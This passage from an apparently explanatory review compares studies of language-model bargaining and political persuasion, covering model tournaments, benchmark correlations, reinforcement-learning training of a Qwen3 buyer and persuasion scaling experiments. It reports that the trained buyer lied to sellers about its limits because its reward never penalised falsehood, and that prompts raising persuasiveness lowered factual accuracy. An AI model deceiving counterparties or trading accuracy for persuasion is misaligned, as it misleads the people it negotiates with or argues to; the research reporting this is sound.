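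The flagships' advantage also depends on whether delay reduces profit. Flagships took an average of 3.25 rounds to agree, and baseline models took 2.75. Liang and Xu told each agent how much of its profit would remain after each extra round, from 90% down to 40%. After subtracting this loss, the flagships kept 65.3% of the possible value and the baseline models 65.4%. Qwen3-Max, the slowest, kept 50.8%, less than any baseline model. These losses are severe for programs that exchange messages in seconds, so the figures before the loss is subtracted are probably closer to what most customers would experience. Still, researchers who claim that capable models create more value should state how long the models may take.

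Tier also only weakly predicts how much value an individual deal creates. Liang and Xu report that tier accounts for 66% of the explained variation, but all the factors together explain only 7% of the variation, so tier accounts for about 5% of the total. That calculation excludes the irrational deals, where the tiers differ most.

### Whether the provider matters more than capability

Liang and Xu conclude that capability determines how much value models create, but that the provider predicts which side gets it better than capability does. When each model bargained with itself, the buyer took between 38% and 42% of the value with OpenAI's models, between 44% and 54% with Google's and between 53% and 91% with Alibaba's. The order of the three companies stayed the same when the agents could exchange only numbers, so it doesn't depend on what they write to each other.

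The published averages for the nine models support a weaker version of this conclusion. Provider accounts for about 64% of the variance between models in the buyer's share, and tier for 16%. For value created, tier accounts for about 46% and provider for 35%. Capability and provider affect the two outcomes differently, but provider matters for both. There is only one model for each combination of provider and tier, so a single unusual model such as Qwen3-Max can change these percentages a great deal.

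Games in which a model plays itself can't show which model bargains better, so the matches between flagship models are more useful. The table gives the buyer's share for every combination, with 240 negotiations in each cell.

| Seller | GPT-5.2 buys | Gemini 3 Pro buys | Qwen3-Max buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 37.9% | 54.3% | 59.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 43.0% | 53.9% | 61.2% |
| Qwen3-Max | 66.4% | 79.0% | 91.4% |

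Qwen3-Max does best as a buyer against each of the three sellers, and GPT-5.2 does worst. The order is roughly reversed when the models sell, with Qwen3-Max giving away far more than the other two. Liang and Xu call Gemini the strongest buyer in matches between companies because it averaged 66.7%, but that average includes games against Qwen3-Max, the weakest seller, and Qwen3-Max's own average against other companies does not.

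A model that bargains skilfully should do well as both buyer and seller. Here, deals involving Qwen3-Max tend to favour the buyer and deals involving GPT-5.2 tend to favour the seller, whichever side the model is on. Each model may treat a different price as normal and stay close to it in either role. That would be a tendency in the sense used in the earlier formulas, and post-training could change it without changing the model's ability. Liang and Xu did not test this explanation, and they leave open what causes the differences between companies.

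Averaging over both roles removes most of this effect. The most unequal result between models from different companies is then Gemini 3 Pro taking about 59% against Qwen3-Max, the same share GPT-5.2 takes against GPT-5-mini. A model's provider therefore predicts well which role it does better in, but these games are no evidence that provider matters more than capability for who wins overall.

Liang and Xu also say that a provider's profile can override capability, citing Qwen3-Max's weakness as a seller. But they matched models from different companies only when both were flagships, and companies' best models can differ in ability. Qwen3-Max could be losing because of Alibaba's training or because it is less capable than its two opponents. A match between Qwen3-Max and GPT-5-mini, with each model playing both roles, would be a more direct test.

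When Liang and Xu doubled the shop's retail price, buyers using the weaker model, GPT-4o-mini, earned an average of $2,782 per negotiation, even after counting failures, while GPT-5.2 buyers earned $2,059. They infer that a more capable buyer does not necessarily get more for its customer. But each buyer faced a seller running the same model, so weak sellers could explain the entire difference.

### Correlations across companies

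Zhang, Chen and colleagues tested far more models, over 30, in *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions*, presented at workshops of the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026. The models played over 5,000 games in which they allocated items, negotiated a treaty or jointly decided how to spend a budget. More capable agents raised the total value of the deals but also took more from weaker opponents. Results shifted from fair to exploitative within the range of current leading models. Unequal ability caused less trouble in treaty bargaining than in the other two kinds of game.

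The "scaling" in the title mostly refers to capability rather than the size of a model's training. Zhang, Chen and colleagues measure capability by a model's Elo rating on LMArena, a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the one they prefer. A small model with good post-training can have a high rating there, so the study can't show what would happen if a developer only made a model larger. It is useful evidence for the correlation claim because it covers many models. The researchers also varied the reasoning budget, which did not reliably improve results.

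*Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions* reports, in another version of its abstract, that results no longer rise steadily with capability when the players' interests conflict strongly. Price haggling is an extreme case of such conflict, so a trend found in cooperative games may not extend to it.

Zhu, Sun and colleagues combined each model's discounts as a buyer, its discounts as a seller and its total profit into one bargaining score. This score correlated at 0.93 with MMLU (a test of academic knowledge), 0.87 with a mathematics benchmark and 0.80 with a science benchmark, but only 0.53 with parameter count.

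How much the 0.93 means depends on the number of models, which the appendix does not state. The main tournament has nine, but the next part of the appendix refers to six, and six is also the number whose sizes the researchers could have looked up or estimated. A standard way to get a 95% interval for a correlation r from n models is to calculate

z = ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r)), with limits z ± 1.96/√(n − 3)

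and convert the limits back into correlations. With nine models, the interval for 0.93 runs from about 0.70 to 0.99. With six, it runs from 0.48 to 0.99. Either way, a positive correlation is likely, but its strength is uncertain. The correlation with size is much less certain. Even with nine models, its interval runs from −0.21 to 0.88, so the data fit both a strong relationship and none.

Comparing models of different ages can also inflate the correlation with MMLU, as it does for other benchmarks. GPT-3.5, the oldest model in the tournament, is the weakest bargainer. It also helps explain the low correlation with size, because Zhu, Sun and colleagues count it as a large model that performs badly. A model can thus be large without being good at academic questions or bargaining.

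Jeon and colleagues' results suggest the same, but from less data. They ran 1,737 games between six models and compared the results with published benchmark scores. Among the five models with MMLU scores, the rank correlation between MMLU score and share of games won is 0.9 for sellers and 0.6 for buyers. With only five models, even 0.9 could be due to chance (p = 0.08).

One of the five also shows that models with nearly equal MMLU scores can bargain very differently. GPT-4-Turbo scored 85.4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro 85.9, yet as sellers they won 8% and 60% of their games. GPT-4-Turbo was the weaker seller even though it scored higher on a programming benchmark, with 86.6 compared with 82.6.

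These win rates also reflect how models respond to instructions, since Jeon and colleagues assigned most players a personality. Competitive sellers won 65% of their games, altruistic ones 15% and those with no assigned personality 33%. A model that faithfully plays an altruistic personality will therefore have a lower win rate. The assigned personality affected GPT-4-Turbo's prices much less than those of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which won most often as both buyer and seller.

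### The claim that better models don't bargain better

Shah, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) conclude the opposite in *LLM Rationalis?*, writing that the ability to negotiate "does not improve with better models". They tested four OpenAI models on the sale of a house. The buyer would pay up to $235,000 and the seller would accept at least $225,000, so there was $10,000 to divide. Each model bargained with itself 100 times, and the researchers compared the results with earlier negotiations between people.

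| Bargainers | Median price | Distance from the midpoint |
|---|---|---|
| People | $230,000 | $0 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | $228,500 | $1,500 |
| o4-mini | $226,300 | $3,700 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | $225,000 | $5,000 |
| GPT-4o-mini | $225,000 | $5,000 |

GPT-4.1-nano, the smaller of the two GPT-4.1 models, came closest to the midpoint, so getting close to it doesn't increase with capability. An equal split also doesn't measure skill, because the same model made both sides' decisions. A price of $225,000, for example, is the best possible deal for the model as buyer and the worst possible deal for it as seller.

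The other measures describe the style of bargaining. Shah and colleagues fit an S-shaped curve to each side's offers:

offer = d + b · tanh(ax − c)

Here x is the turn, d is the centre of the offers, b is half the distance the party is willing to move, a is how quickly it moves and c is when it moves. These give two measures, burstiness, which is the top speed of the concessions, and rigidity, which is the share of the negotiation that falls outside the rapid movement. People scored higher than most of the models on both. Nobody matched these models with a common opponent, so the results don't show that a model with more human-like curves would get better prices.

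The choice of models is also too narrow for the conclusion. All four are small versions from one company, released within about a year of each other. The study includes no leading model and no statistical test of whether capability predicts results. Two of the four also faced other models in the tournament by Zhu, Sun and colleagues. There, o4-mini was among the best as both buyer and seller, while GPT-4o-mini earned less in total as a seller because it closed too few deals.

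Shah and colleagues also found a weakness that is harder to dismiss. When they varied each side's alternatives and how urgently it needed a deal, the models often failed to use an advantage. With full information about the house, GPT-4o-mini settled at a median of $225,000 in all six situations. Even when o4-mini's buyers had other options and no hurry, they paid a median of $235,000, their limit. Results from these four models can't show whether larger models use such advantages better.

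Part of the rigidity may come from the prompts. The researchers criticise buyers for opening at exactly $225,000, the seller's minimum, but the buyer's "target price is $225,000" in the prompts they print for these situations. A model that opens there may only be following its instructions.

### What the two measures can reconcile

Separating value created from value claimed removes much of the apparent conflict. In Shah and colleagues' house sale, the parties negotiated only the price, and each model bargained with itself. The study could therefore detect progress on either measure only through a change in how often the parties reached an acceptable deal. Its result is compatible with both the gains in the supply game and the larger shares that stronger models take from weaker ones.

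The same distinction explains how Zhang, Chen and colleagues can find both more cooperation and more exploitation. A stronger agent may notice that its opponent cares little about one item, propose a trade that benefits both, and keep most of the gain. The weaker side's result depends on whether the larger total makes up for its smaller share. If the total rises from $40 to $55 but the weaker side's share falls from 50% to 35%, its gain drops from $20 to about $19.

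Some results disagree even when they all measure value claimed. Larger Qwen2.5 models claimed more value as sellers against a fixed opponent, yet Qwen3-Max is the weakest seller of the three flagships. Both results could be true if size improves haggling within a generation but Alibaba's later training made its models settle for lower prices. Running all the Qwen3 sizes against one opponent would show whether larger models in that family are also better sellers. In PieArena, the ranking of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 also reverses when they negotiate over several issues instead of price alone.

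Showing that newer models create more value will require harder games. The three flagship models that Liang and Xu tested, all from 2025, already reach 98% to 100% of the maximum in the supply game, so a later model could negotiate far better and still gain less than two percentage points.

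## What training, reasoning and prompts add to bargaining

The comparisons so far were between different models, which usually differed in size, age and training all at once. Researchers can also keep the same model and change one thing about it, for example by training it to haggle, letting it reason before it answers, or rewriting its instructions. If it then bargains much better at the same size, better bargaining doesn't require a larger model.

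### A buyer rewarded for low prices

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, trained a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters to buy products from Amazon listings. The buyer knows its budget B, the seller knows its cost C, and they have six rounds to agree on a price P. If they agree, the buyer's reward is

R = (B − P) / |B − C|

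with values below −1 raised to −1. When a profitable deal is possible, this is simply the buyer's share of the surplus.

In one test the product is a cologne with a list price of $70. The buyer's budget is $56 and the seller's cost is $23.24. Before training, the buyer offers $50, the seller asks for $60, and the buyer announces that its maximum is $56 and pays it, for a reward of zero. After training, it opens at $10, moves to $25 and gets the cologne for $30:

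(56 − 30) / (56 − 23.24) = 26 / 32.76 = 0.79

The low opening also lowered the seller's counteroffer, from $60 after the $50 offer to $30 after the $10 offer.

Talks that end without a deal earn zero, and a buyer who offers more than its budget or breaks the required format gets −1. The formula also gives −1 for any purchase when the seller's cost C exceeds the budget B, because the program stops the seller from going below cost and the buyer therefore overpays by at least C − B. The buyer always does better by walking away than by paying more than its budget.

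At each training step, the buyer negotiated eight times over each of 64 products. The learning method compares each attempt with the average of the eight for that product and makes the choices in the better attempts more likely. Over 60 steps, the buyer completed about 31,000 negotiations, all against a seller running on the original Qwen3 model without this training.

Liu and colleagues divide the training into four phases. In the first 12 steps, the buyer's opening offers fell from close to its budget to far below it, and its reward rose. From steps 12 to 20, it opened so low that the seller kept refusing. Fewer negotiations ended in a deal than at any other time, and the talks ran long. Between steps 20 and 30, the buyer opened slightly higher and the deal rate recovered. After that, its openings fell again, but about 90% of negotiations still ended in a deal.

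They attribute the last phase's success to persuasion. The trained buyer does use persuasive language, some of it false. For example, it tells the cologne seller that it can go no higher than $30. Nothing in the reward discourages lying. But the buyer's words and prices changed together during training, so it may mainly have learned which sequence of offers this seller accepts. Repeating the same offers without the messages would show how much the words contribute.

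The table shows results for 128 products that the buyer had not seen, with four negotiations for each.

| Buyer | Parameters | Reward | Deal rate | Share of surplus per deal | Offers above budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, trained to bargain | 30 billion | 0.766 | 92.0% | 83.9% | 0.1% |
| GPT-5.4, with reasoning | Undisclosed | 0.402 | 91.8% | 43.8% | 0.0% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 1 trillion | 0.342 | 91.2% | 37.0% | 0.2% |
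| DeepSeek-V3.1, with reasoning | 671 billion | 0.324 | 91.8% | 32.7% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3, no bargaining training | 235 billion | 0.112 | 79.3% | 16.8% | 2.3% |
| Qwen3, no bargaining training | 30 billion | 0.013 | 73.4% | 23.9% | 10.4% |
| Qwen3, no bargaining training | 4 billion | −0.113 | 51.6% | 9.0% | 6.5% |

The last three rows allow a rough comparison by model size. Reward rises with size, as the size claim predicts, but the 235-billion-parameter model takes a smaller share per deal than the 30-billion one. Its reward is still higher because it closes more deals and exceeds its budget less often. Making the model nearly eight times larger adds about 0.10 to the reward, while training the 30-billion-parameter model adds about 0.75.

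### How far the training transfers

The main test favours the trained buyer because it practised against the same seller, with the same kinds of product and the same rules, while GPT-5.4 and the other models had not faced that seller before. The trained buyer's win shows that a specialist can outdo much larger generalists at its own task, but not that it bargains better in general.

Liu and colleagues therefore tested the buyers against GPT-5.4 as the seller. The trained buyer's reward fell to 0.408, but GPT-5.4 got only 0.182 when buying from itself. Both buyers lost about half their earlier reward, so most of the fall probably came from facing a tougher seller. If the trained buyer had only memorised the weaknesses of the seller it trained against, it should have lost a much larger share of its reward than GPT-5.4 did.

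The exact figures are doubtful, because the paper also reports 0.408 as the trained buyer's average share per completed deal, and a quarter of its negotiations failed. If 0.408 is the share per completed deal, the reward is only about 0.31, which still beats GPT-5.4. The buyer's tough bargaining also lost it some purchases. It closed 75% of the possible deals with the new seller, compared with 91% for GPT-5.4, so a customer who badly needs the product might be better off with GPT-5.4.

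In other trials, the original Qwen3 seller had instructions to beg, to insult the buyer, or to refuse almost every offer. The trained buyer earned 0.70, 0.50 and 0.12 respectively, and beat every other model each time. It closed 40% of the deals with the stubborn seller, compared with 7% for GPT-5.4. These trials vary the seller's manner but not the underlying model, so they are weaker evidence of transfer than the games against GPT-5.4.

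The agent never sold anything, negotiated over more than one issue or faced a person. Liu and colleagues don't report scores on mathematics, coding or other general benchmarks from before and after the training, so we don't know whether the model's general capability changed, although its size stayed fixed. Its other skills may have got worse, because they set to zero a penalty that some developers use to keep a model close to its original behaviour during this kind of training.

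### Imitation and reinforcement learning

Bergemann and colleagues trained smaller Qwen3 models, with 8 billion and 14 billion parameters, in the environment they built for their tournament. The models first learned to imitate transcripts of DeepSeek-R1 bargaining with itself. Reinforcement learning then rewarded them for their results against GPT-4.1. The researchers tested each version against GPT-4.1 and against o3-mini, which they had not used in training.

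| Measure | Before training | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B buyer's share against GPT-4.1 | 22.4% | 40.8% | 20.4% |
| 8B buyer's share against o3-mini | 11.2% | 36.1% | 11.6% |
| 14B seller's deal rate with GPT-4.1 | 97.3% | 49.3% | 99.0% |
| 14B seller's deal rate with o3-mini | 94.5% | 41.0% | 95.5% |
| 8B seller's sales at a loss to o3-mini, when no good deal existed | 4.0% | 0.25% | 6.5% |

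Imitation roughly doubled the models' share of the surplus in most conditions but generally lowered their deal rates. Reinforcement learning then reversed both changes. Only the 8-billion-parameter buyer closed more deals after imitation (69.8% with GPT-4.1, up from 53.5%), probably because it had previously been too weak to negotiate coherently.

Imitation raised the sellers' share of the surplus when they made a deal but lowered their deal rate, so whether it helped depends on which change was larger. The 14-billion-parameter seller originally closed 97.3% of possible deals with GPT-4.1 and took 39.4% of the surplus in them, or about 38% of everything available. After imitation, its deal rate was 49.3% and no version of the seller averaged more than 68% of the surplus in any price band. It therefore took at most 34% of what was available, earning less even though it bargained harder. After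 reinforcement learning, it closed 99% of possible deals and took 40.2% of the surplus in them, or about 40% of the total, slightly more than it took originally. The 8-billion-parameter seller gained overall from imitation, because its share against GPT-4.1 rose from 32.5% to 60.6% and its deal rate fell by only about 10 points.

Bergemann and colleagues blame the reward for the reversal. A model could earn up to 1.5 points for issuing valid commands and bargaining consistently, plus up to one point for its share of the surplus. Walking away and selling at a loss both earned zero points for surplus, so the model had no reason to prefer walking away. That can explain why the 8-billion-parameter seller sold at a loss.

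Giving zero for no deal is a weaker explanation for the falling share, because Liu and colleagues did the same and their buyer became far tougher. The consistency rule may have contributed. A model lost 0.25 points, equivalent to 25 percentage points of surplus, if it accepted a deal worse than one it had already rejected, and accepting early avoids that risk. The two studies also used different opponents and starting points, and nobody has trained the same model with each reward to see which difference matters.

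After imitation training, the 8-billion-parameter seller captured 60.6% of the surplus, compared with 39.4% for the untrained 14-billion-parameter seller. But it learned by copying the far larger DeepSeek-R1, which is a form of distillation. The buyer that Liu and colleagues trained had no such teacher, so it is better evidence that bargaining can improve without more scale. The 14-billion-parameter seller also remained better at avoiding losses. It sold at a loss in at most 0.25% of the impossible cases at every stage, whereas the smaller seller did so in 4% before any training. With only two models, size is just one possible reason for this difference.

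### Two answers about reasoning

Two studies seem to disagree about whether test-time compute helps. Hakimov, Bernard and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Thought*, found large gains from turning reasoning on. Averaged over three games and three languages, GPT-5's score rose from 61.1 to 92.5 out of 100, at about four times the cost, and Claude 4's rose from 62.6 to 86.6. Zhang and colleagues found no reliable gain.

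The games Hakimov and colleagues chose reward cooperation and careful calculation. In Clean Up, each player sees only its own grid of objects, and the two must make their grids identical, so their interests don't conflict. In Air Balloon Survival, each player has private values for the items, and the two must agree on which to keep within a weight limit. The score is highest when both do well, so exploiting the other player lowers it.

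Deal or No Deal, in which players divide books, hats and balls, comes closest to ordinary bargaining. In one version, the players try to maximise their combined points. In the other, each tries to maximise its own, but the score measures only whether one player could have gained more without the other losing anything. If both players value every item, giving everything to one of them earns the maximum score. Players also get nothing if their final proposals conflict, so keeping track of the agreement matters a lot.

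All of these games are self-play, so they don't show whether reasoning helps GPT-5 claim more from a different opponent.

The benefit also depended on the model and the game. In English, reasoning raised GPT-5's score in Deal or No Deal from 32.3 to 87.9, while Claude 4 scored 90.1 without it and 94.4 with it. Claude 4 gained mostly in the balloon game, from 26.2 to 83.8. Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters averaged 35.7, and its reasoning counterpart averaged 15.1. The counterpart is a separate model that another developer trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, so something other than reasoning may have lowered the score.

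Zhang and colleagues matched unequal agents in games of up to ten and gave them different amounts of reasoning. Going from no reasoning to some may help much more than going from some to a lot. The abstract doesn't give effect sizes or say which measure failed to improve, so we can't tell from it whether extra reasoning was useless or helped in some games and hurt in others.

The tests by Liu and colleagues could reconcile the two findings. They include five models with reasoning on and off, all buying from the same Qwen3 seller.

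| Buyer | Reward, off → on | Deal rate, off → on | Share per deal, off → on |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.354 → 0.402 | 84.4% → 91.8% | 42.9% → 43.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.261 → 0.324 | 85.9% → 91.8% | 32.9% → 32.7% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.286 → 0.234 | 78.1% → 77.5% | 40.3% → 34.9% |
| gpt-oss-20b | −0.063 → 0.117 | 58.4% → 67.0% | 12.7% → 17.2% |
| Qwen3 30B, switchable version | −0.218 → −0.007 | 52.9% → 66.8% | 5.0% → 9.5% |

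Reasoning raised the reward of four of the five models, but it left the share per deal almost unchanged for GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek-V3.1 and lowered it for gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. The main benefit was more completed deals and fewer mistakes. For example, the Qwen3 model whose reasoning can be switched on or off exceeded its budget in 25.4% of negotiations without reasoning and 6.3% with it. The two weakest buyers gained most, partly because they had more mistakes to eliminate. Reasoning thus seems to help a model follow the rules, do the arithmetic and find an acceptable deal, which is most of what the cooperative games measure, but it does little to help a competent bargainer get a better price.

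One reason may be that models don't act on what they work out. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026) tested agents in negotiations over several issues and found that they could usually identify what the other side valued but did not consistently use this to get something in return. In the desk sale, a seller like this might notice that the buyer doesn't mind waiting a week, accept the later delivery, and then lower the price anyway. The paper also found that opening offers and a habit of accommodating the other side shaped the talks more than planning over several turns did. Extra reasoning can improve the seller's picture of the buyer without changing that habit, whereas training on the final price rewards the model only for what it does.

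### Changing only the instructions

Prompts are the easiest thing to change. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues, PNAS, 2026) describes a competition run by MIT researchers. People from many countries wrote instructions for AI negotiators, which then negotiated with each other over 180,000 times. Warm agents tended to do better on all the main measures, while dominant agents were especially good at claiming value. Warmth and dominance are tendencies, so users may be able to change bargaining results without changing a model's ability.

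These are associations, and people who write warm prompts may also write better ones. Adding only a request for warmth to otherwise identical prompts would be a clearer test. The agents also faced other entries in the same competition. A warm agent may do well when most opponents respond to friendliness but badly against an opponent like the buyer that Liu and colleagues trained, which kept pressing for a low price even when the seller begged.

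A prompt can also include preparation. Hakimov and colleagues cite the MIT competition as evidence that written reasoning makes results more consistent in negotiations where both sides can gain. PieArena's planning scaffold raised the value of completed deals for many models, although some then completed fewer deals. As with reasoning, the better-supported benefit of preparation is an increase in the value created.

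Oh and colleagues also use their MERIT score to improve negotiators. According to Bergemann and colleagues, the method adds feedback about a buyer's results to its prompt, which helps the model anticipate its opponent. Such feedback reveals what the tester counts as success, and part of any gain may come from that information. A human buyer who learned that the score rewards a large drop from the opening price would also bargain differently.

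### What separate training does to a general factor

Bargaining performance can improve with model size and also with separate training. Among Qwen3 models not trained to bargain, larger ones earned more, but a 30-billion-parameter model overtook all of them after practice. The evidence for separate training is strongest for claiming value in sales where only the price is negotiated. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* treats capability as the main factor in creating value, but none of these training experiments tested that, because their negotiations were only about price.

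Model size may also limit what training can achieve. The buyer in the study by Liu and colleagues could already hold a conversation and usually keep to the rules before training. A model with half a billion parameters might never become capable enough to learn from rewards for better prices. Running the same training on several sizes of Qwen3 would show whether the gap between large and small models shrinks, stays the same or grows.

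A general factor computed from today's models reflects which skills their developers chose to train. Suppose general capability and bargaining currently correlate at 0.80, and both have a standard deviation of 1. Developers then give half of the models bargaining training that raises their bargaining scores by 2. If they choose the models without regard to general capability, the training adds 1 to the variance of the bargaining scores, and the correlation falls to

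0.80 / √(1 + 1) = 0.57

If they train only the more capable half, the correlation instead rises to about 0.88 (assuming capability follows a bell curve). The training is equally effective in both cases and general capability never changes, but bargaining would seem to depend more on the general factor in this case and less in the other.

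## Whether persuasion improves with scale

The claim that larger models do better has been tested better in persuasion than in bargaining. Researchers gave open models of very different sizes the same post-training and had them argue with thousands of people. The larger models were more persuasive, but several changes that needed less compute had as large an effect as a tenfold increase in compute.

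### Measuring a change of mind

An experimenter randomly assigns people to a treatment group, which reads a model's argument or talks with the model, or to a control group, which does neither. Everyone then rates a political statement from 0 (disagree) to 100 (agree). The persuasive effect is the difference between the two groups' averages, in percentage points. If both groups start at 50, and the treatment group ends at 59 and the control group at 51, the effect is 8 points rather than 9, because the treated people would probably have moved one point anyway.

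People disagree so widely about politics that small differences between models are hard to detect. Suppose ratings have a standard deviation of 30 points and each group has 1,000 people. The standard error of the effect is then

30 × √(2/1,000) = 1.3 points

which is nearly as large as the effects of scale in these experiments. Asking people for their opinion beforehand helps. If the ratings before and after correlate at 0.9, adjusting for the first one reduces the standard error to 1.3 × √(1 − 0.9²), or about 0.6.

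Some researchers use a model as the listener instead, which is cheaper. In *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025), larger models persuaded more, but the listener was always Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. Arguments that persuade such a small model may not persuade voters.

### Short messages from 24 models

In *Evidence of a Log Scaling Law for Political Persuasion*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2024) made the first detailed estimate of how persuasiveness changes with model size. They fine-tuned 22 open models, ranging from 70 million to 72 billion parameters, on the same 10,000 instruction-following examples. Each of these models, along with GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 3 Opus, wrote 30 messages of about 200 words on ten American political issues. The 25,982 participants each read one of these messages, a message by a human author, or nothing.

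The effect rose in a straight line with the natural logarithm of the number of parameters, N:

effect = constant + 1.26 × ln(N)

Doubling a model's size therefore added about 0.9 points, and making it ten times larger added about 2.9. Hackenburg and colleagues call this sharply diminishing returns, which is true per parameter, since going from 10 billion to 100 billion parameters adds no more than going from 1 billion to 10 billion. But a logarithmic relation does not imply a ceiling, because a developer who makes each model ten times larger than the last would gain the same amount each time.

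The two commercial models did suggest one. Their sizes are secret, so the researchers assumed 300 billion parameters. At that size, the formula predicts that they would be about 4.7 points more persuasive than a 7-billion-parameter model, yet neither was significantly more persuasive than Qwen1.5-7B. Qwen may have been unusually persuasive for its size, or the commercial models' different post-training may have made them less persuasive.

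### What task completion explains

To find out why larger models persuaded more, the researchers gave each message one point for readable English, one for staying on topic and one for arguing the correct side. They called the total, from 0 to 3, task completion. Both commercial models averaged 3, and models that averaged 2 or less persuaded nobody. When the researchers controlled for this score, the effect of size shrank toward zero and was no longer statistically significant. Message length, readability, and moral or emotional language did not reliably predict persuasion.

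Task completion may be a statistical mediator, a step through which size affects persuasion. Larger models write more coherently, and coherent messages persuade. The effect of size would still be real, since enlarging a model that can barely write English would make it more persuasive, but the gains would stop once every message is coherent and on topic.

The evidence for such a stop is weaker. A dull argument and a brilliant one both score 3, so the measure cannot show whether larger models argue better once they are coherent. Task completion also rises closely with size, so the two are hard to separate with only 24 models, and an effect that is not significant need not be zero. Coherence was not assigned at random either, so better training data could improve a model's coherence and its arguments separately. Hackenburg and colleagues did not plan this analysis in advance, and they warn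 readers to treat the inference cautiously.

### The same chat training for every model

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, moved from messages to conversations. Their three experiments involved 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom, 19 models and 707 political positions, with conversations lasting nine minutes on average. GPT-4o's persuasive effect was 41% larger in conversation than with a 200-word message.

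The researchers measured scale by the compute used in pre-training. By this measure, Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters has about twice the scale of Qwen1.5 with 14 billion, because Meta trained Llama 3 on nearly four times as much text.

To separate the effect of scale from that of post-training, the researchers trained open base models on the same 100,000 general conversations, unrelated to persuasion. These "chat-tuned" models differ about 5,000-fold in compute. The table compares them with models that kept their developers' own post-training.

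| Models | Gain for ten times the compute | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Same chat tuning | 1.83 points | 1.42 to 2.25 |
| Developers' own post-training | 0.32 points | −1.18 to 1.85 |
| All models together | 1.59 points | 1.07 to 2.13 |

The first row is the strongest evidence so far that scale improves a social skill. A gain of 1.83 points per tenfold increase in scale puts the largest chat-tuned model about 6.8 points above the smallest. A curve did not predict the results significantly better than a straight line, so these conversations showed no sign of the ceiling that the task-completion account predicts.

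Although the models were tuned the same way, they differ in more than scale. The two chat-tuned models with the most compute are both Llamas, so Meta's choice of training data may account for part of the slope. And if large models need more than 100,000 examples to reach their best performance, the slope is too low.

Hackenburg and colleagues' slope does not support their suggestion that scale may help more in conversation than in static messages. The 2024 slope was about 2.9 points for ten times the parameters, which is also ten times the compute if the amount of training text stays the same. The 2024 sample included much smaller models that wrote incoherent text, which may have made its slope steeper.

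In the version published in *Science*, Hackenburg and colleagues use the pooled curve to forecast the effect of more compute. The leading models of early 2025 moved people by 10.6 points. Ten times their compute would add 1.59 points, and a hundred times would add 3.19. This forecast applies a slope that comes largely from the chat-tuned models to commercial models, whose own slope was only 0.32 points per tenfold increase in compute. The interval around 0.32 includes 1.59, so the forecast could still be right, but a direct test found a lower slope for the commercial models than for the chat-tuned ones.

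Results for individual commercial models show why their slope is so uncertain. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved people by 11.8 points. GPT-4.5, which had an estimated 5.5 times as much compute as GPT-4o, moved them by 10.5, and Grok-3, with about 12 times as much as GPT-4o, by 9.1. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o, thought to be the same size as the March version, moved them by only 8.6.

### Gains without more compute

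The same experiments show how much a developer or user could gain without a larger model. The table's last column gives the change in the percentage of claims that an automated fact-checker rated accurate.

| Change | Persuasive effect | Accurate claims |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times the compute (predicted) | +1.59 | n/a |
| A hundred times the compute (predicted) | +3.19 | n/a |
| March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of August 2024 | +3.50 | −12.5 |
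| Best of at least 12 replies, open models | +2.32 | −2.2 |
| Imitating persuasive conversations, open models | +0.26 (not significant) | +4.9 |
| Prompt asking for facts and evidence | +2.29 | −16 for the March 2025 version of GPT-4o |
| Personal information about the listener | +0.43 | n/a |

On the pooled curve, matching the difference between the two versions of GPT-4o would take about 160 times the compute. Outsiders don't know what OpenAI changed, but if the underlying model was the same, the gain came from post-training.

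For the result in the fourth row, Hackenburg and colleagues trained a copy of GPT-4o on 56,283 conversations to predict how much each possible reply would change the listener's opinion. At every turn, the persuading model wrote at least 12 replies and the trained copy picked one. This raised the effect of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. They classify the method as post-training and conclude that people with little computing power could build highly persuasive systems. But the method leaves the small model's parameters unchanged. It uses more test-time compute and adds a scaffold that contains a much larger model, so the result does not show that an 8-billion-parameter model can persuade as well on its own.

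The prompt also affected persuasion. Asking for facts and evidence produced an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for an instruction simply to be as persuasive as possible. Two techniques from human campaigning, appealing to the listener's moral values and drawing out the listener's views before arguing, did worse than the simple instruction.

### More claims, and more false ones

Hackenburg and colleagues attribute much of this to information density, the number of checkable claims in a conversation. Across the prompts, each additional claim was associated with 0.30 more points of persuasion. Differences in density accounted for 44% of the explainable variation in persuasion across all conditions.

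The density of claims cannot explain every gain in persuasion. Having GPT-4o choose the best of 12 replies raised persuasion by 2.32 points but added only 1.15 claims per conversation. At 0.30 points each, those claims would account for about 0.35 points, so GPT-4o must also have been selecting replies for other qualities.

Overall, 81% of the models' claims were accurate, but the changes that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under the other prompts. Among the chat-tuned models, however, larger ones were both more persuasive and more accurate. Someone looking only at commercial models could wrongly conclude that models become less truthful as they grow.

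The false claims do not seem to have caused the persuasion. When the researchers told Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters to invent information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. A model that has to supply many facts may run out of true ones that support its case.

### Newer models and the choice of prompt

Those experiments ended in May 2025. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven later models on 19,145 people in two experiments, in August and November 2025. Its figures are changes in the percentage of people who took the model's side, so they cannot be compared with average shifts on a 100-point scale. In the first experiment, conversations about university fees for illegal immigrants raised support by an average of 20.3 percentage points, and a campaign video raised it by 13.5.

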